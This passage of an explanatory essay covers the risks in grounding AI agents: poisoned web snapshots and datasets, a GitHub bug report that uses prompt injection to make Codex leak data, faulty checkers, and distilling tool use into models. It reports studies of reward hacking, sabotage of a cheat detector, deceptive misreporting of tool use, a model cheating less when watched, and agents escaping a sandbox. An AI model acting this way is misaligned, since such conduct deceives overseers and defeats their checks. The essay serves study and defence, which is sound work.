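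Results on a fixed collection may also not carry over to the web. Chen and colleagues made the collection almost a hundred times as large by adding millions of other pages. The ranking of search tools stayed the same, as they concluded, but for one of the two agents, Qwen3-32B, the advantage of vector search over word matching shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 1.7. Both agents were weak, so it is unclear what would happen with a strong one.

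Frozen pages can still be wrong. The students checked that the documents supported the benchmark's answers, but not that the documents were correct. The collection also contains the evidence for its questions only because o3 already had the answers when it searched. It may not contain the evidence for a new question, and an agent will get an outdated answer if the facts have changed since the pages were copied.

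### Corrupting a snapshot

An attacker can also change a page before someone copies it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. Both target collections used to train models, but an agent that searches such a collection would face the same problem.

Many image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and distributing the images would be expensive or legally risky. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put different images at the listed addresses without changing the list itself.

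An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Far fewer may be enough. When Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (about 0.00025%) in their own copy and trained a model on it, the model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time. An attacker could also target a new list, since 0.1% of another collection, COYO-700M, was already for sale for less than $1,000 on the day it came out.

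To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and recorded the requests sent to them. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message instead of an image. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

The other attack needs only a few minutes' control of a page. Wikipedia publishes a copy of all its English articles twice a month. When Carlini and colleagues studied it, the program that made the copy went through the articles in a fixed order, so they could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An attacker could vandalise the article just before then, and the copy would keep the vandalism permanently, even though editors would soon repair the live page.

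The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have got into 6.5% of English articles, and up to 25.3% in one of the smaller languages. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably prevent an attack on this scale. But an attacker interested in one question may need to change only one article. The frozen copy of that article would be less reliable than the live page, because freezing it stops later corrections as well as later attacks.

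Hashes can protect a list of image addresses. Whoever compiles the list records the hash of each image, and the downloading software discards any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten collections, six added hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download tool. However, three large collections released after the warning still had no hashes.

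This check is sound but wasteful. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Many of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures, but the check would discard them all. Looser hashes still match after small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one. Neither kind of hash detects poisoning that happened before the maintainer computed the hash.

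Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Vandalism that lasts 2.5 hours on average would then have only about a one in ten chance of getting into the copy. Wikipedia could also wait a day before releasing a copy and apply the corrections trusted moderators make in the meantime. In the researchers' data, editors reversed about half of the vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikipedia has adopted either remedy.

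### A collection chosen by editors

Waiting for moderators makes a snapshot more like a collection whose editors decide what gets in, so an unknown author can't add a page overnight. For example, a stranger can't add a document to the Pilsudski Institute's records, the archive that Jeffries studied.

Careful editing doesn't scale well. Students verified about 5,000 supporting documents for BrowseComp-Plus, only 5% of the collection. The rest came straight from search results. The documents average about 5,200 words, so reading them all once at 250 words a minute would take about 35,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work. Checking whether their claims were true would take far longer.

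Editors also make mistakes, which an attacker may exploit. Carlini and colleagues warn that somebody could make a series of small changes that each look acceptable to a human reviewer but together affect a model. A strictly selected collection is also small, so it won't cover most questions, and filters can remove the experiences of marginalised people along with the bad material.

### Approved sites

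A list of approved sites restricts where an agent can go, but the content of those sites can still change. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how such restrictions work for the coding agent Codex when it runs on OpenAI's servers. A setup script with full internet access first installs the necessary software. The agent then takes over, by default with no internet access. Users can allow access to all sites, to sites they choose, or to a preset list of about 70 domains that programmers often need, including github.com and pypi.org. They can also limit the agent to requests meant for reading and block those that send data, such as form submissions.

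But GitHub is a site where millions of people publish code and comments. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported there. The report includes instructions to run a command that appears to reproduce the bug but sends information from the user's latest code change to an outside server, and Codex runs it.

The list can't prevent Codex from reading this bug report, because it checks only the domain name. GitHub delivers maintainers' instructions and strangers' bug reports from the same domain, so approving the site allows both. An approved site is a trusted source only if everyone who can post on it is trustworthy, and anyone can publish a Python package on pypi.org.

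The ready-made list would have blocked the leak in OpenAI's example, since the outside server isn't on it. An agent that could send data to GitHub might still publish the same information there. Allowing only read requests makes this harder but doesn't prevent every leak, because the address an agent requests can contain data, which the owner of an approved site could read. In July, the package service in OpenAI's research sandbox was in effect an approved service, and its flaws gave the agents a way out.

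A domain can also change after it has been approved. If it expires, the next owner inherits the approval, just as buyers of expired domains inherited places in image collections. The current owner can also point it at a different machine, including one inside the user's private network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which covers Codex on a user's own computer, says that Codex looks up each domain before connecting and blocks those that lead to private machines. However, the owner could change the destination between the check and the connection, so OpenAI advises users who expect such attacks to add controls at a lower level of the network.

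### Searching saved pages

Codex also has a separate web search tool, which by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. An attacker therefore can't write a page and have the agent read it a minute later, or show the agent something different from what other visitors see. The search also doesn't contact the site, so the site's owner learns nothing from it.

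Strangers still wrote the pages in the index, so a page with a hidden instruction may enter it. OpenAI says that this mode reduces exposure to prompt injection but warns users to treat the results as untrusted. The results also aren't repeatable as they are with BrowseComp-Plus, because users can choose saved pages, live pages or no search, but not a particular version of the index.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company combines these restrictions for its own staff. Staff members' agents can search only saved pages. They can connect freely to a few approved domains but cannot connect to Pastebin, a text-sharing site. A person or a second model must approve any unfamiliar domain. This setup is more restrictive than the ready-made list, but it still requires a judgment about each new domain.

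### A private copy of an application

Some tasks require an agent to change things as well as read them. A developer can let it practise on a *replica*, a private copy of an application with made-up data. As with a disposable machine, mistakes do no harm and the next agent can start from the same state.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks of this kind for 33 desktop applications, including browsers and office software. AI agents wrote a checking program for each application. When an agent finishes a task, the program checks whether the application's files, databases and settings match what the task required.

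The researchers asked people to judge 120 finished tasks. The checking programs agreed with the human judgments on 113 tasks, while a language model that relied on screenshots and the agent's record agreed on 95. Small mistakes are easy to miss in a screenshot. For example, an agent may type two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The program can tell the difference because it reads the cells themselves.

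Wei and colleagues ran the programs on 450 practice tasks and compared their verdicts with a language model's. They traced 76 disagreements to faults in the programs and repaired 68 of them, which raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. This method can't find a fault when the program and the model make the same mistake. The researchers also left out 17 tasks that a program couldn't fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes, so the result of 113 out of 120 applies only to tasks that a program can fully check.

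A checker that works on one copy of a service may also fail on another. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had two DeepSeek models write checkers for replicas of four web services, including Slack, then changed the starting data but not the instructions. One task was to assign a garden plot to Rashida and keep the plot's initial status. The status was "Active" when the models wrote the checkers and "Dormant" in the changed replica. One checker had "Active" written into its code, so it rejected agents that correctly left the plot dormant and accepted those that wrongly made it active. Another compared the status before and after the task and worked in both cases.

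Ning and colleagues then used such checkers to decide when an agent's work was finished. If the checker rejected the work, the agent received a message to continue. They tested 44 pairings of a checker with an agent's run, each from two points in the run. The agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of the 33 pairings where the checker made no errors on the changed data, but in only 1 of the 11 where it made any.

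In one of those 11, the agent had correctly assigned two issues to the current "Backend" team, but the checker still had an older team on record and rejected the work. The agent moved the issues to the old team, and the checker accepted them. Agents did better without a checker. Starting partway through a task, they delivered correct work in 42 of 44 cases when told only to finish the job and preserve what they had done, compared with 33 of 44 with a checker. These results come from two models from one company, but they show that a faulty checker can make an agent undo correct work.

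Success in a replica also doesn't guarantee success in the real application, which may have rules or data that the replica lacks. For most purposes, a replica can't replace the real application. An agent can practise paying a bill in a replica, but it has to use the real bank to pay a real bill.

### Tiers between a calculator and the open web

Each arrangement removes some risks and leaves others. The table applies when the sandbox around any private copy works and the agent has no other tools.

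| Source | Who can write to it | Can someone reproduce a result? | Can data leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Its developers | Yes | No |
| Replica of an application | Its developers, and the agent while it works | Yes, from the same starting state | No |
| Collection chosen by editors | The editors and the authors they accept | Yes, if the editors keep each version | No, if the agent searches a local copy |
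| Fixed copy of web pages | Anyone, until somebody makes the copy | Yes, with the same search tool | No, if the agent searches a local copy |
| Search of saved pages | Anyone whose page enters the index | Not once the index changes | Search terms go to the company that runs the index |
| Approved sites | Anyone who can post on them | Not once the pages change | Yes, to those sites |
| Open web | Anyone | Not once the pages change | Yes, to any site |

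## Training tool use into the model

Developers use test suites, proof checkers and replicas to train agents as well as to test them. When an agent completes a task with a tool's help, developers can train another model, or a later version of the same one, to imitate the record of its work. This is the distillation half of Christiano's scheme. The checks on the agent's work don't automatically apply to the model that learns from it.

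### Training on what the checker accepts

Developers usually have a model attempt many problems, use a checker to discard the failed attempts, and train the model on the rest. The improved model then makes the next batch of attempts.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied an early form of this loop to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each problem, and the researchers kept the attempts whose answers were correct. When the model failed, they gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then trained the model on the kept attempts and this new reasoning, with the hints removed so that it would learn to solve the problems without them. Each round retrained the original GPT-J on attempts from the latest version of the model.

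One of the tasks was to add two numbers of up to five digits. At first, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds of training, it got 89.5% of all the sums right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on sums without any reasoning. The filter let only correct answers into the training data, but it did not check the answers the trained model gave afterwards, and about one in ten of those was wrong.

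STaR also checked only the final answer and not the reasoning, which is a bigger problem on multiple-choice questions because guesses are more often right. If a model reasons soundly on half of a set of five-choice questions and guesses on the rest, the check keeps 50 sound attempts and about 10 lucky guesses out of every 100, so about 17% of the training examples contain bad reasoning.

Lean checks every step of a proof, so a flawed proof is much less likely to pass by luck. When the Meituan team trained *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, it kept only proofs that compiled and left the theorem unaltered, and it used each round's model to generate attempts for the next round. The finished model proved only 41.5% of the problems in PutnamBench, with up to 220 attempts at each. But users can also run Lean on the model's new proofs, so most failures waste computing time rather than leave them with a false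 theorem.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a model has learned to do arithmetic without a calculator and gets each step right 99% of the time. If a calculation has 50 steps, each of which uses the previous result, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 61%. A calculator would evaluate all 50 steps correctly, apart from faults as rare as the Pentium's, although the model could still give it the wrong sum. To finish 99% of such calculations unaided, the model could make no more than about one error in 5,000 steps.

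*CWM* (2025) presents a model that learned to imitate the Python interpreter by predicting, line by line, what a program does. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), its training data included records of more than 120 million functions running, and it can predict a program's behaviour without running it. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, tested it on 800 short programs, and it predicted the output correctly for 85.0%. The real interpreter would score 100%, because the test counts its output as correct.

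Rahmani then chained simple functions that change a piece of text, for example by reversing the case of its letters. The model got 95.3% of single functions right, but only 75% of chains of two and 25% of chains of five. If the errors had been independent, it would have got about 79% of the chains of five right. The 95.3% may be slightly too high, because Rahmani kept only functions on which the model had scored at least 90%, but even 90% per function would give 59%. On numbers, lists and other data that are not text, the model got all 70 chains of five right. Rahmani attributes the difference to the way language models split text into chunks, since one small change can regroup all the characters around it.

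Another test resembled Christiano and colleagues' permutation task. A program reshuffled the values of five variables between 8 and 128 times, and accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, so that the model only had to work out the result, accuracy at 128 steps was 90%, or about 99.9% per step. Most of the failures therefore came from the model writing down the wrong next command, which made every later result wrong too.

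### Learning to call the tool

A model trained on the work of an agent that uses a tool may learn to use the tool well or to answer without it. If the model keeps calling a calculator, each new calculation is as reliable as those in the training examples.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*. An agent based on a 32-billion-parameter model answered 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems, using a Python interpreter and a search tool over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The researchers discarded the attempts with wrong answers and trained much smaller models on the rest. The small models learned to produce the agent's reasoning and its tool calls, but not the tools' outputs, which the tools themselves would supply.

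They compared these models with others that had learned from written reasoning alone. Tool use raised the average score across eight test sets from 33.5% to 39.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 13.6% to 19.2% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on arithmetic with large numbers from 56.8% to 64.2%, and on one set of factual questions from 26.8% to 48.4%. However, it lowered that model's accuracy from 61.8% to 54.0% on a set of mathematics problems, some of which require algebraic insight that code does little to provide.

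Because it kept the interpreter, the small agent could also check its steps. It wrote eight versions of each step, dropped those whose code failed to run, and chose the most common result. This raised the average scores a little more, although code that runs can still be wrong.

A model that has a tool may not use it enough. The smaller models searched less often than the larger ones and often relied on the first document they found, even when it lacked the answer. Kang and colleagues also tried prompting the large agent to plan before acting. This helped with harder mathematics, but the models trained on the resulting examples searched less, and the researchers warn that such models may give incorrect facts from memory.

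### Learning to answer without the tool

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialCLI*, trained one model in both ways and tested each version with and without the tools. The questions, such as which of three teddy bears is farthest away, were about photographs, and each had six possible answers. The tools were specialised vision models that locate objects, trace their outlines, estimate distances and work out which way things face.

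The researchers recorded the model's successful attempts with these tools and made two sets of training examples from them. One set kept the tool calls. For the other, they rewrote each attempt as prose that described what the tools had found and reasoned from it to the answer, as if the model had seen it all itself.

| Training | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 66.5% |
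| Examples with tool calls | 42.2% | 89.0% |
| Examples rewritten as prose | 71.1% | 62.6% |
| Both | 72.7% | 91.3% |

The model that learned only to call the tools lost more than half of its accuracy when the researchers took the tools away. The model that learned only to answer directly did worse with the tools than without them. Training on both sets gave the best results both with and without the tools, but the resulting model still made about three times as many errors without them. The benchmark may favour the tools somewhat, since the researchers selected its questions using vision models similar to the tools. The tools are also trained models that make mistakes, so they are not sound checkers.

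In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) gradually removed a model's access to tools. The model could call programs that read text, extract data from charts and locate objects. Every call returned a real result at the start of the main training, but over the next 500 rounds the software withheld the results of more and more calls. The model then had to write the missing result itself and continue from there. The real tool still ran, hidden from the model, and the model earned a reward for matching its output.

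By the end of training, the model's invented results scored 0.783 out of 1 for similarity to the real ones. Removing the tools and the instructions about them lowered its average accuracy by less than 1.6% in relative terms, and it answered 3.6 times as fast. The method succeeded, but the trained model still writes tool requests and fills in the results itself, so its record contains readings from tools that never ran. A checker that looks up signed receipts, like Basu's, would find none for these readings.

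Cui and colleagues also found a limit on what a model can learn to do without its tools. Software reduces each photograph to a fixed resolution before the model sees it. For some questions, the detail needed to answer survives this reduction, and the tool only helps the model read it. For others, the detail is lost, and the tool recovers it from the original photograph. Among questions that a model trained without tools got wrong, ordinary training with tools taught the model to answer up to 19% of the first kind without a tool. For the second kind, the figure stayed at about 2%, which the researchers regard as noise.

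The same limit should apply to calculators and search engines. A model can learn to multiply two numbers, if imperfectly, because the question contains everything needed to work out the answer. But nothing in the question "Who runs this company?" determines the answer, so a model can only memorise the name that was correct when the training data was collected.

### Cheats that multiply

Test suites sometimes accept code that cheats, and a model that trains on accepted work learns the cheat along with everything else. The cheat can then spread. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts cheat and always pass, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Cheats then make up 4.8% of what the checker accepts. If the next model imitates that mixture exactly and gets no better at honest work, the odds of cheating rise fivefold each round:

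| Round | Share of attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 86% |

The growth slows if honest attempts pass more often, and stops if they always pass. But developers most want a model to improve on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely pass.

Training on cheats may affect more than the code a model writes. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew allowed such cheats. One cheat was to end the test program early with an exit code that signals success.

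Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When asked to help write a program for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed 75–90% of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. Because the researchers chose exploitable tasks and taught the model the tricks, the experiment shows that such training can cause wider misbehaviour but doesn't measure how often this happens by accident.

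*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a milder effect in a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to hack unit tests during reinforcement learning. The model became more deceptive about its tool use as training went on, while a comparison model became less so. If a model misreports which tools it ran, someone who reads only its final report may believe that it ran a check when it didn't.

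Removing every cheat from the training data may not be enough. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told one model to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase texts on other subjects, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of it. A filter that checked the content of each paraphrase would have flagged nothing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this kind of transfer to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, developers may be able to avoid it by training differently. But researchers have also seen it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how it fine-tunes them.

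### Facts without their sources

Suppose an agent answers that a battery factory employs 400 people and links to a newspaper article. If developers train a model on the question and the answer, the model may later output "400" without opening any page, so the user has no link to follow. If the newspaper corrects the figure to 250, an agent that searches can find the correction, but the trained model will keep outputting 400 until developers retrain it.

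Kang and colleagues' method reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Their small models don't learn to reproduce the retrieved pages, but they do learn the reasoning and final answers that follow, which often repeat facts from those pages. The researchers could filter out wrong answers because they already knew the right ones, but developers have no list of right answers for most questions that people ask a search engine.

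Training could also prolong a poisoning attack. Deleting a planted page protects agents that search the web later. But once the page's false claim is in a model's training data, deleting the page has no effect on the model, which may repeat the claim to people who never search for the subject. A single example might have little effect, but an attacker who reaches many of the agents that produce training data could plant many examples.

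### Keeping a check on the trained model

The most direct remedy is to keep the tool. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, this took about nine times as much text per question (2,480 tokens, or word fragments, compared with 274). The tool must also be available whenever the model runs. A model that keeps a web search tool also remains exposed to instructions hidden in web pages.

Sometimes developers can remove the tool and still use software to check the model's answers. For example, a model could propose the factors of 8,051 from memory, and software could multiply them before anyone used the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a general version called Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed checker tests each answer through a series of queries to the trained model. The checker must withstand every possible strategy for getting a wrong answer accepted. The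 model only has to pass the check on most of the questions people typically ask, so a weak model has more answers rejected, but the accepted ones are no less reliable. This takes some computation for each answer, and it works only where somebody can write such a checker.

If checking every answer is impractical, developers can check a random sample. A sample of 300 answers with no errors is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, because at a 1% rate there is only about a 5% chance of drawing such a sample. But an error rate of 1% per step still spoils 39% of 50-step calculations. To show that the rate is below one in 5,000, developers would need about 15,000 answers with no errors. Checking that many is easy for arithmetic, where they could just as well check every answer, but it takes a lot of work when a person has to read each one. Developers also learn little from a random sample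 about inputs that an attacker chooses. The sample may even mislead them if the model can tell when somebody is checking. Sonnet 5.5, for example, cheated less when Ghosh told it that the session was recorded.

Developers can keep factual sources outside the model's parameters. Kang and colleagues' small models looked facts up in a copy of Wikipedia, so anyone could correct an article without retraining the models, and an agent could cite the article it used. But somebody has to maintain the collection and protect it from poisoning, and every question requires a search. The model must also follow the source when the source contradicts what the model learned in training. Developers can also record which pages each training example relied on. If a page turns out to be false, they can find and remove the affected examples, although they still have to retrain the model.

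### Alternating amplification and distillation

In Christiano's scheme, the distilled model becomes a helper in the next round of amplification. Suppose the first round used a calculator and the distilled model learned to do the arithmetic itself, with 99% accuracy. If the next round's task needs 50 of its answers, about 39% of the attempts will contain an error. A sound check on the final result would discard those attempts, wasting only the work spent on them. Without one, the errors would become training examples for the next distilled model.

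In 2018, OpenAI distinguished expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, which reinforces an existing training signal, from iterated amplification, which builds one from scratch. STaR and LongCat-Flash-Prover are closer to expert iteration. STaR checks its outputs against known answers and LongCat-Flash-Prover uses Lean's kernel, so a model's mistakes in one round don't change the standard in the next. In iterated amplification, the standard depends on the previous model, so it can deteriorate along with the model.

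A scheme that alternates amplification and distillation can limit this by distilling the skill of using a tool and supplying the real tool in every round. Subanswers that a calculator can produce would then be as reliable in the hundredth round as in the first. But the scheme would never produce a model that works quickly on its own, which is the purpose of distillation. It also would not help with subquestions that no tool can check, such as how to break up the problem.
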